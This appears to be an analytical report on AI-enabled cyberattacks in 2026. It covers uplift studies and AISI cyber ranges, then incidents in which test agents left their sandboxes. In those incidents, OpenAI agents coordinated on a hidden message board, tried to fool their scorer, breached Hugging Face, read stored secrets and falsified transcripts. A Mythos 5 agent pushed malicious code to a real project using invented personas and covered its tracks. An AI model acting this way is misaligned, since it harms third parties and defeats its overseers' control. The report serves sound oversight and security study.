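In late August, attackers were exploiting two flaws together in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, before a fix existed. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. The security firm GreyNoise believes they used language models to build their exploits. In one case, they took control of the victim's whole network within minutes of first getting in.

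Attackers needed only about a day for Log4Shell in 2021, so four days is not unusually fast. But AI may have changed how often attackers move this quickly. Log4Shell was an exceptional flaw that drew attention from attackers everywhere, whereas the few people skilled enough to attack a printer program this quickly would once have had to choose it over other targets.

### What the zero-day counts can show

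Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. The monthly rate was 11 earlier in the year and averaged 8 in 2025. The rise is probably not due to chance. If zero-days occurred independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. But zero-days often occur in groups. For example, attackers used the two PaperCut flaws as a pair, so a single campaign could add two to the August total.

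The count also doesn't record which tools the attackers used. It includes a zero-day once somebody notices an attack and identifies the flaw used. Defenders also had better AI in 2026, so they may have noticed attacks they would have missed a year earlier. exploit_agent, at least as Google describes it, cannot have added to the count, because a flaw with a published fix is no longer a zero-day.

Google's wider figures are also hard to interpret. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news story on the company's September analysis, that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days". If the two sets of figures cover the same flaws, combining them gives a rather different picture.

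| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 12.4 |
| Others, by subtraction | 2.6 | 5.2 |

On these numbers, exploitation of flaws that already had a fix doubled, which supports Google's explanation. But zero-days account for more than 60% of the increase, partly because of August. Either Google's explanation is incomplete or the two counts use different definitions.

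Attackers also had more flaws to choose from. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and many came from a handful of vendors. AI-assisted searches by defenders surely account for some of that growth, but submissions to the US national vulnerability database had already risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, mostly before agents could do such searches.

AI can contribute to attacks even when the attackers don't use it. In early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of it becoming public, and five more were within a week, though all six could have written their exploits without AI.

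### How far to trust the vendors

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google announced its November findings in a post that also promoted Google AI Threat Defense, which uses its Gemini models. Google therefore has a commercial reason to call the moment a "critical inflection point", as Vanderlee did. But two months earlier Google had said that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks, though a more alarming statement would have helped sales just as much. Its incident-response business also gives it access to evidence that few outsiders see.

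The press coverage adds less confirmation than it seems to, because Otto, Riley, Markovic and Information Age all worked from the same Google report. Their accounts also differ somewhat on the extent of the autonomy. The concrete claims, such as those about the files on the server and the content of the comments, deserve the most trust because Google would risk embarrassment if another investigator contradicted them. "First" is best read as the first that Google has found. Forecasts about what attackers will do next are the least reliable claims and the most closely tied to the product.

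Public authorities have no products to sell, but they are not fully independent sources. The FBI took its count of exposed ARTEX panels from outside researchers. Its alert also said that a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint published six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts in the same passage. Attempted sign-ins may fail, so the figure isn't reliable evidence of 2,250 successful break-ins.

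Official warnings make it unlikely that agent attacks were invented for marketing. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. But "numerous" is vague, and the FBI did not name the victims or the attackers.

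## Controlled tests of how much AI helps an attacker

Official warnings and company reports show that attackers use agents, but they rarely show what the same attackers could have done without them. Researchers have tried to find out in three ways. Some give people hacking exercises and let only half of them use AI. Others leave an agent alone on a practice network and record how far it gets. One team put agents and professional testers on the same working network. Only the first method directly measures how much AI helps. The other two measure what an agent can do, and someone then has to judge how much that would help an attacker.

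### Novices with chatbots, then an agent without novices

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, an American research non-profit. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. It had 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not. Between September 2025 and January 2026, all participants worked on challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The main measure was whether a participant completed any of three attack chains, each an intrusion from start to finish.

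Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them.

A trial of this size can barely detect a gap of 18 points. In an invented example, if 16 of 39 novices with AI finished and 9 of 39 without it did, the difference would be 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 38. AI might have done nothing for these novices, or it might have more than doubled their success rate. RAND's result is therefore poor evidence either that chatbots helped or that they didn't.

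AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. Comparing only the people who finished can also hide part of the benefit. If AI helps some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times raise the AI group's average. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups.

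RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, using two models from early 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the trial's participants had been given eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process hung.

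This follow-up had no new participants, so its results apply to novices only if they would use the agent as the researchers did. A novice might fail to install the software or not notice that it had stopped. These problems would change the conclusion only if they were very common. Even if half of all novices never got the agent working, the other half could finish chains that almost nobody finished in the trial.

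One of the models also found and used progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which gave it a head start and saved it time and money. This suggests a danger for a company that cleans up only part of an intrusion, since the next attacker's agent may continue from where the last one stopped.

The targets in both studies were passive, and neither study measured how much AI helps defenders. If an agent raised an attacker's chance of getting into Pellworth from 10% to 40%, but new AI monitoring stopped three-quarters of the intrusions, a test of attack alone would show an uplift of 30 percentage points even though Pellworth was no worse off. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would be more realistic but much more expensive.

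Defenders may gain less than attackers from the same models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. A defensive agent that wrongly locks out Pellworth's drivers stops the milk deliveries, while an attacker whose agent crashes a server loses only an hour.

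Other studies of people using AI disagree about who benefits. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The experienced teams gained and the weaker ones did not. The organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training, and teams that choose to use agents may differ from the others in other ways too. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers one explanation. Experts gave the AI better technical detail, while many novices repeated their prompts, hoping for an answer. But some people with little or no knowledge of such contests learned fast enough from the AI to solve challenges they could not otherwise have attempted.

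Expertise matters most when a person has to direct the AI at every step, so it should matter less as agents need less direction. The obvious way to test this is a trial that randomly assigns novices to work with or without a 2026 agent, but none seems to have been published.

### Thirty-two steps through a simulated company

AISI also tests agents alone, on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", an agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a company's network and steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps include reconnaissance, stealing credentials, lateral movement and working out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

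In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Counting steps can exaggerate an agent's progress. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI paper, reports that the best run at that time completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). Those steps would have taken an expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours (43%), so the last ten steps contained more than half of the work. The later estimate for the same range is 20 hours, which gives an idea of how uncertain these human times are.

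Models still improved quickly. With the same allowance of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. Increasing the allowance to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker can pay for more tokens without knowing anything more about hacking.

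The Last Ones has no active defenders, lacks security features that many companies have, and doesn't penalize the agent for setting off alerts. At Pellworth, an agent that tried a stolen password on every machine might be locked out within minutes, but on the range it could carry on. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access to them, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

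### How to work out a doubling time

AISI estimates how fast agents are improving from a separate set of shorter tasks. It first estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes. The doubling time follows from how the horizon grows:

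doubling time = months elapsed ÷ number of doublings

Suppose the best model in January has a horizon of 15 minutes, and the best one nine months later has a horizon of 60 minutes. The horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is 4.5 months. If the longer tasks would actually take an expert 90 minutes rather than 60, there were about 2.6 doublings and the doubling time is 3.5 months. But if every estimate of human time is wrong by the same proportion, the errors cancel out and the doubling time is still 4.5 months.

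AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* fits a curve through several models. In February 2026, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the estimate was 8 months. Over a year, horizons grow 2.8-fold if they double every 8 months and 5.9-fold if they double every 4.7 months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

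The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that another group, Lyptus Research, tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The two groups' estimates roughly agree despite different success rates and token limits, which makes both more credible.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend. It is hard to say by how much, because the tasks had become too easy. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

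Doubling the length of task an agent can complete also does not double the danger to any particular company. If breaking into Pellworth takes an expert six hours, an agent becomes a serious threat when its horizon grows from four hours to eight. If the break-in takes an expert only three hours, the agent was already a serious threat with a four-hour horizon.

### A harder network with no planted route

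By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted by the designers for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help.

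| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

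Ten attempts are too few to show small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve attempts would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the model's true success rate were below about 78%.

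GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Contrasting those five months with the five-hour run, as some reports do, compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

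Agents on AISI's ranges formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents work this way on its ranges before. This behaviour is strong evidence that an agent can now do work that once required a skilled researcher.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of the test. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services or real users. It had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and one Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A set-up error also gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so although they had no login credentials, they began almost as if they had already gained a foothold. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

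OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were also off (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with these models.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, also reports a large jump. In attacks on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular rates as elite.

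### Agents and professionals on a university's network

Simulations lack the clutter of a network that people use every day. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared ten professional testers with six existing AI agents and one the researchers built, called ARTEMIS. They tested, with permission, a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. Each tester and agent got an ordinary student's account and up to ten hours.

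ARTEMIS ran in two versions, one using GPT-5 alone and the other mixing models from several companies. The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version came seventh. The score combined how serious each flaw was with how hard it was to find and exploit. This weighting is partly subjective, but it hardly affects the mixed version's rank, which would still be second by seriousness alone and third by difficulty or by the number of valid findings.

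Lin and colleagues put a professional at $60 an hour and say that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour. The $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional. The last column below assumes ten paid hours for everyone.

| Tester | Valid findings | False alarms | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 2 | $59 | $66 |
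| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 5 | $18 | $30 |
| Average professional | 6.9 | 0.2 | $60 | $87 |
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 0 | $60 | $46 |

The best professional therefore found flaws more cheaply than the better version of ARTEMIS. The GPT-5 version was the cheapest per finding, but its findings were less serious, and it raised nearly one false alarm for each real flaw, which someone would have to weed out. The ARTEMIS costs also exclude the researcher who watched every run and could stop it.

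About a third of ARTEMIS's submissions were false alarms, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, the agent reported that a password had worked when the site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. ARTEMIS also handled graphical programs badly, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it got into an older server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page.

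When ARTEMIS found a promising lead, it could send another agent to investigate while it carried on, with up to eight agents working at once. One of the best professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. When the researchers retested it with hints on four flaws it had missed, it found all four.

The study shows that an agent built on 2025 models could do much of a professional's work on a real network. It didn't test people using such an agent, so its evidence is more about replacing labour than about uplift. The university's staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks, and people may make better use of a second week than agents would.

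### The same exercises a year apart

Forescout, a company that sells security products, tested 50 AI models in 2025 on finding and exploiting simple flaws. Of these, 55% failed to find the flaws and 93% failed to exploit them. In 2026, Forescout repeated the exercises with eight models. All eight found the flaws, four wrote a working exploit for the easier of the two exploitation exercises, and two did so for the harder one.

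The improvement is probably real, but it is smaller than the difference in percentages. In 2025, Forescout tested many weak models, including some sold on criminal forums. In 2026, it chose successors to the best performers, along with other strong models. It also switched from chatbots to agents. In 2025, a researcher had worked through the exploits with each model, and that help seems to have mattered. One of Google's 2025 models managed the harder exploit with guidance, while its successor failed working alone.

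Forescout also tested the eight models on an older version of OpenNDS, a real program for managing Wi-Fi logins, in which Forescout's staff had already found serious flaws. Each model had five attempts. Of the 40 runs, 5 found a real and serious flaw, 28 raised false alarms and 7 found nothing that met the test's criteria. One of the successful runs, by Claude Opus 4.6, found a flaw that the staff had missed. Kimi K2.5, an open model from China, had solved all the simple exercises, but all five of its runs on OpenNDS raised false alarms.

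### Skill, speed, cost and number of targets

The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of uplift than for others.

| Kind of uplift | What it would mean for an attack on Pellworth | Evidence from controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Someone gets in who could not have done so alone | Inconclusive for chatbots, strong but indirect for agents |
| Speed | The same attacker gets in sooner | Mixed |
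| Cost | The same attack takes less money or paid labour | Strongest |
| Number of targets | The same attacker also tries 29 other dairies | Almost none |

The evidence on cost is the strongest because researchers can take the figures directly from bills, and all three kinds of test suggest that AI saves money. RAND's agent solved every challenge for less than $20, and the cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost under a third of a professional's wage. A median run on Zero Energy cost as much as 2.8 hours of a professional's time, and a professional probably could not have broken into that network in an afternoon. The bills leave out the work of setting up the agents and checking what they report, so the true saving is smaller.

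An agent's speed depends on the task. RAND's agent needed less than an hour for challenges that most people could not solve in eight hours. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for most of a day, and ARTEMIS had the same ten hours as the professionals and did not beat the best of them. An agent's most dependable advantage may be that it can work overnight.

None of these tests let an agent loose on many organisations at once, for good reason. The effect on numbers has to be worked out from the cost:

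expected break-ins = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × success rate

Suppose an attacker has $10,000. A hired expert who needs 40 hours per target at $60 an hour can attempt about four companies and, at an invented success rate of 80%, gets into about three. An AI agent that costs $168 per attempt can try 59 companies and, even if it succeeds at only one in ten, gets into about six. An agent can therefore be much worse than an expert at any one target and still break into more companies for the same money.

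Officials report a similar pattern in real attacks. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says AI has made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that attacks will increase in speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in attackers' aims.

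### Why a high score may not mean more harm

Breaking in is only part of a crime. Suppose an extortion gang spends 20 hours getting into each victim's network and 80 hours sorting the stolen files, negotiating and moving the money. An agent that did the whole break-in instantly might have gone from zero to a perfect score on a cyber range, but it would let the gang attack only a quarter more victims in the same time. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring the tasks that hold attackers back most, since a little help there could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

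Skill at exercises may also fail to carry over to real systems, as happened with Kimi K2.5. Even when it does, defenders may fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November software makers were fixing flaws at a rapidly rising rate, while experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC still expected attacks to increase.

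The safeguards that AISI switched off are a further barrier for ordinary users, but they don't restrict people who use models that anyone can download and modify. In July, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the strongest closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that one such model, released in November, matched a leading closed model from June on three newer ranges, though neither completed the hardest. A high score with the safeguards off may therefore be a fair forecast of the capabilities attackers will have within a year.

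### What attackers have that the tests leave out

An attacker can try repeatedly, so a model that completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, if each attempt is independent and the target doesn't react. An attacker can also pay for longer runs. AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens, partly because models without a limit succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. On its ranges, models were still improving when they reached a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times as many.

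The software around a model also affects its results. On the university's network, GPT-5 ranked seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and last in a third system. Anyone who had tested it only in the third system would have badly underestimated what it could do. Claude Code refused the task and found nothing, but the same underlying model did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. A person can also help by rescuing an agent that is stuck or pointing out something it has overlooked, but most tests of agents forbid this.

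Real attackers also have internet access, which Zero Energy's agents lacked. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened internet access generally after agents in an earlier test acted against real people. Attackers can choose their victims as well, so they can look for a business with an outdated website instead of attacking a network that experts spent five months securing.

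Results also go out of date quickly. RAND published its trial results in May 2026, but the trial used models from August 2025 or earlier. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it nearly quadrupled between August and May.

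## The 2026 safety tests that attacked outside systems

Tests of an agent's hacking ability are supposed to stay on a practice network, but in the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. Unlike GTG-1002's operators, who wanted their intrusions to succeed, the testers did not want these attacks and had the authority to stop their agents. The time they took to do so is therefore a fairly direct measure of the oversight gap.

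In the most serious case, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not how OpenAI's staff responded. Information about who decided what therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, though much of it is unflattering to the company.

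### Tasks with no honest solution

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Two models took part in the attack: the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and its creators say some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Many of the agents looked for a way to cheat instead of reporting failure. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

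The agents left their test environment through flaws in shared infrastructure. OpenAI thinks they were looking for the answers to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI set impossible tasks by accident. A persistent agent with a lot of time and no honest way to finish is more likely to try dishonest ones, and OpenAI found that agents participated more in the message board the longer it let them reason. Checking first that the tasks were possible might have removed much of the pressure to act dishonestly before any alarm was needed.

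### The warnings before July

Agents in earlier training runs had built a message board by late May and used it to help one another reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using a shared software service to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

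OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One likely explanation is that the activity looked like part of the test, since a hacking test produces scans and break-in attempts all day. But these agents were scanning their operator's network, which was not one of their targets. Oversight failed here because OpenAI's staff misjudged a problem they had seen and could have stopped.

They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service a day before the alert. OpenAI did not find the evidence until 5 July.

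### An outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the service as an administrator. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with the known flaw blocked, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July.

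Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. It had fixed one flaw, but the agents still had the same unsolvable tasks and still tended to look for flaws together. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at this point, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but that information had not reached the people best placed to object to a restart.

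OpenAI had the rebuilt service running early on 6 July, but less than two days later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. That afternoon they started a new message board using a different method.

OpenAI probably had its best chance to prevent the breach when it restarted the tests. Staff had seen a scan and some odd messages on 27 June, but by 7 July they knew that test agents had taken over part of the company's own infrastructure, which they had discovered only two days earlier. A longer pause would have delayed some test results, including results for a model that OpenAI had no plans to sell.

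### The breach that the victim found first

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production machines. They gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute.

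Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known. Hugging Face could see an intruder but couldn't identify it. It contacted the FBI and, on 16 July, told the public. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

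| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning alert, 27 June | Breach of Hugging Face begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July | Breach begins, 11 July | 3 days 5 hours |
| Breach begins, 11 July | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Scanning alert, 27 June | OpenAI begins to stop the test, 19 July | 22 days |
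| Breach begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 10 days |

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model and its close relatives had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June, the breach might still have happened. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet three days later. An earlier stop would have helped only if someone had asked why the agents were cooperating and kept the test closed until they knew.

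### The safeguards that OpenAI had removed

The agents ran without several protections that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial coding agent. They had no automatic review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen and either blocks them or refers them to the user.

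OpenAI removed the filters to measure what the models could do. A filter would have flagged the ExploitGym tasks, so the score would have measured the filter instead of the models' abilities. The company also needs to know how dangerous a model is without protection before deciding how much to add.

This argument is convincing for the filters but weaker for the other two safeguards. If a model is being tested on a practice copy of Pellworth's website, a filter that blocks all hacking makes the test useless. A reviewer that knows the test's scope could let the agent attack the copy and stop it from touching the real site, and the score would still measure hacking ability. Instructions to stay in scope might lower an agent's score somewhat by making it avoid attacks that are allowed, but OpenAI could have run the test with and without them and measured the difference.

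In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring the commercial instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. Automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. Both results come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safe. A hundredfold reduction may also offer less protection when agents share what they find. If it applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and a single agent found the 14 leaked credentials and posted them for the rest.

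### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's main promise is that AI models will monitor its agents' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, as they already did for some internal coding work. It aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts should page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

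Those two limits can be compared with what happened on 19 July:

time to stop = time to notify staff + time to decide + time to shut down

On that day, the first shutdown came 334 minutes after the alert. Under the new rule, the wait should be about 60 minutes plus the time the shutdown takes. The agents began reading the stored secrets about 160 minutes after the alert, so a prompt pause would have prevented that theft.

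OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company had an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. The rule about pausing seems more important than the earlier warning, because on-call staff are now supposed to justify continuing a test, whereas in June they apparently had to justify stopping it.

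The company also plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised cooperation between agents, and to decide in advance who may pause a test and who must approve restarting it. These plans address the failure in early July, when one group of staff knew about the message board and another was responsible for responding. OpenAI has also tightened its network controls. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

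AI monitoring also has limits. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors see. Both may be right, since they may be describing different records, but a monitor can assess only the records it receives. People cannot easily review the transcripts themselves. METR received about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

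OpenAI announced in November that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). Their value will depend on whether they can stop a test or only comment on it.

### A real volunteer in a British test

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its testing systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all related tests and contained the incident in about an hour.

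The agent had invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, according to an AISI finding reproduced in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). It also sent deceptive messages to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

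AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off their cyber filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. The software developer Simon Willison called the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of the incident.

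The agents had a goal and an open connection, but not the written rules naming the systems in scope that a human penetration tester would have had. AISI told Cyber Daily that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave well without being told every limit. That was a reasonable hope a year earlier, but by 28 July OpenAI had already described agents that attacked another company during a test.

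AISI's monitoring worked much faster than OpenAI's, though partly by luck. The way data was leaving the system triggered the alert, and an agent that deceived people over an ordinary connection might not have set it off. A maintainer stopped the malicious code without knowing that a test was under way. AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and plans to add real-time monitoring and finer network controls.

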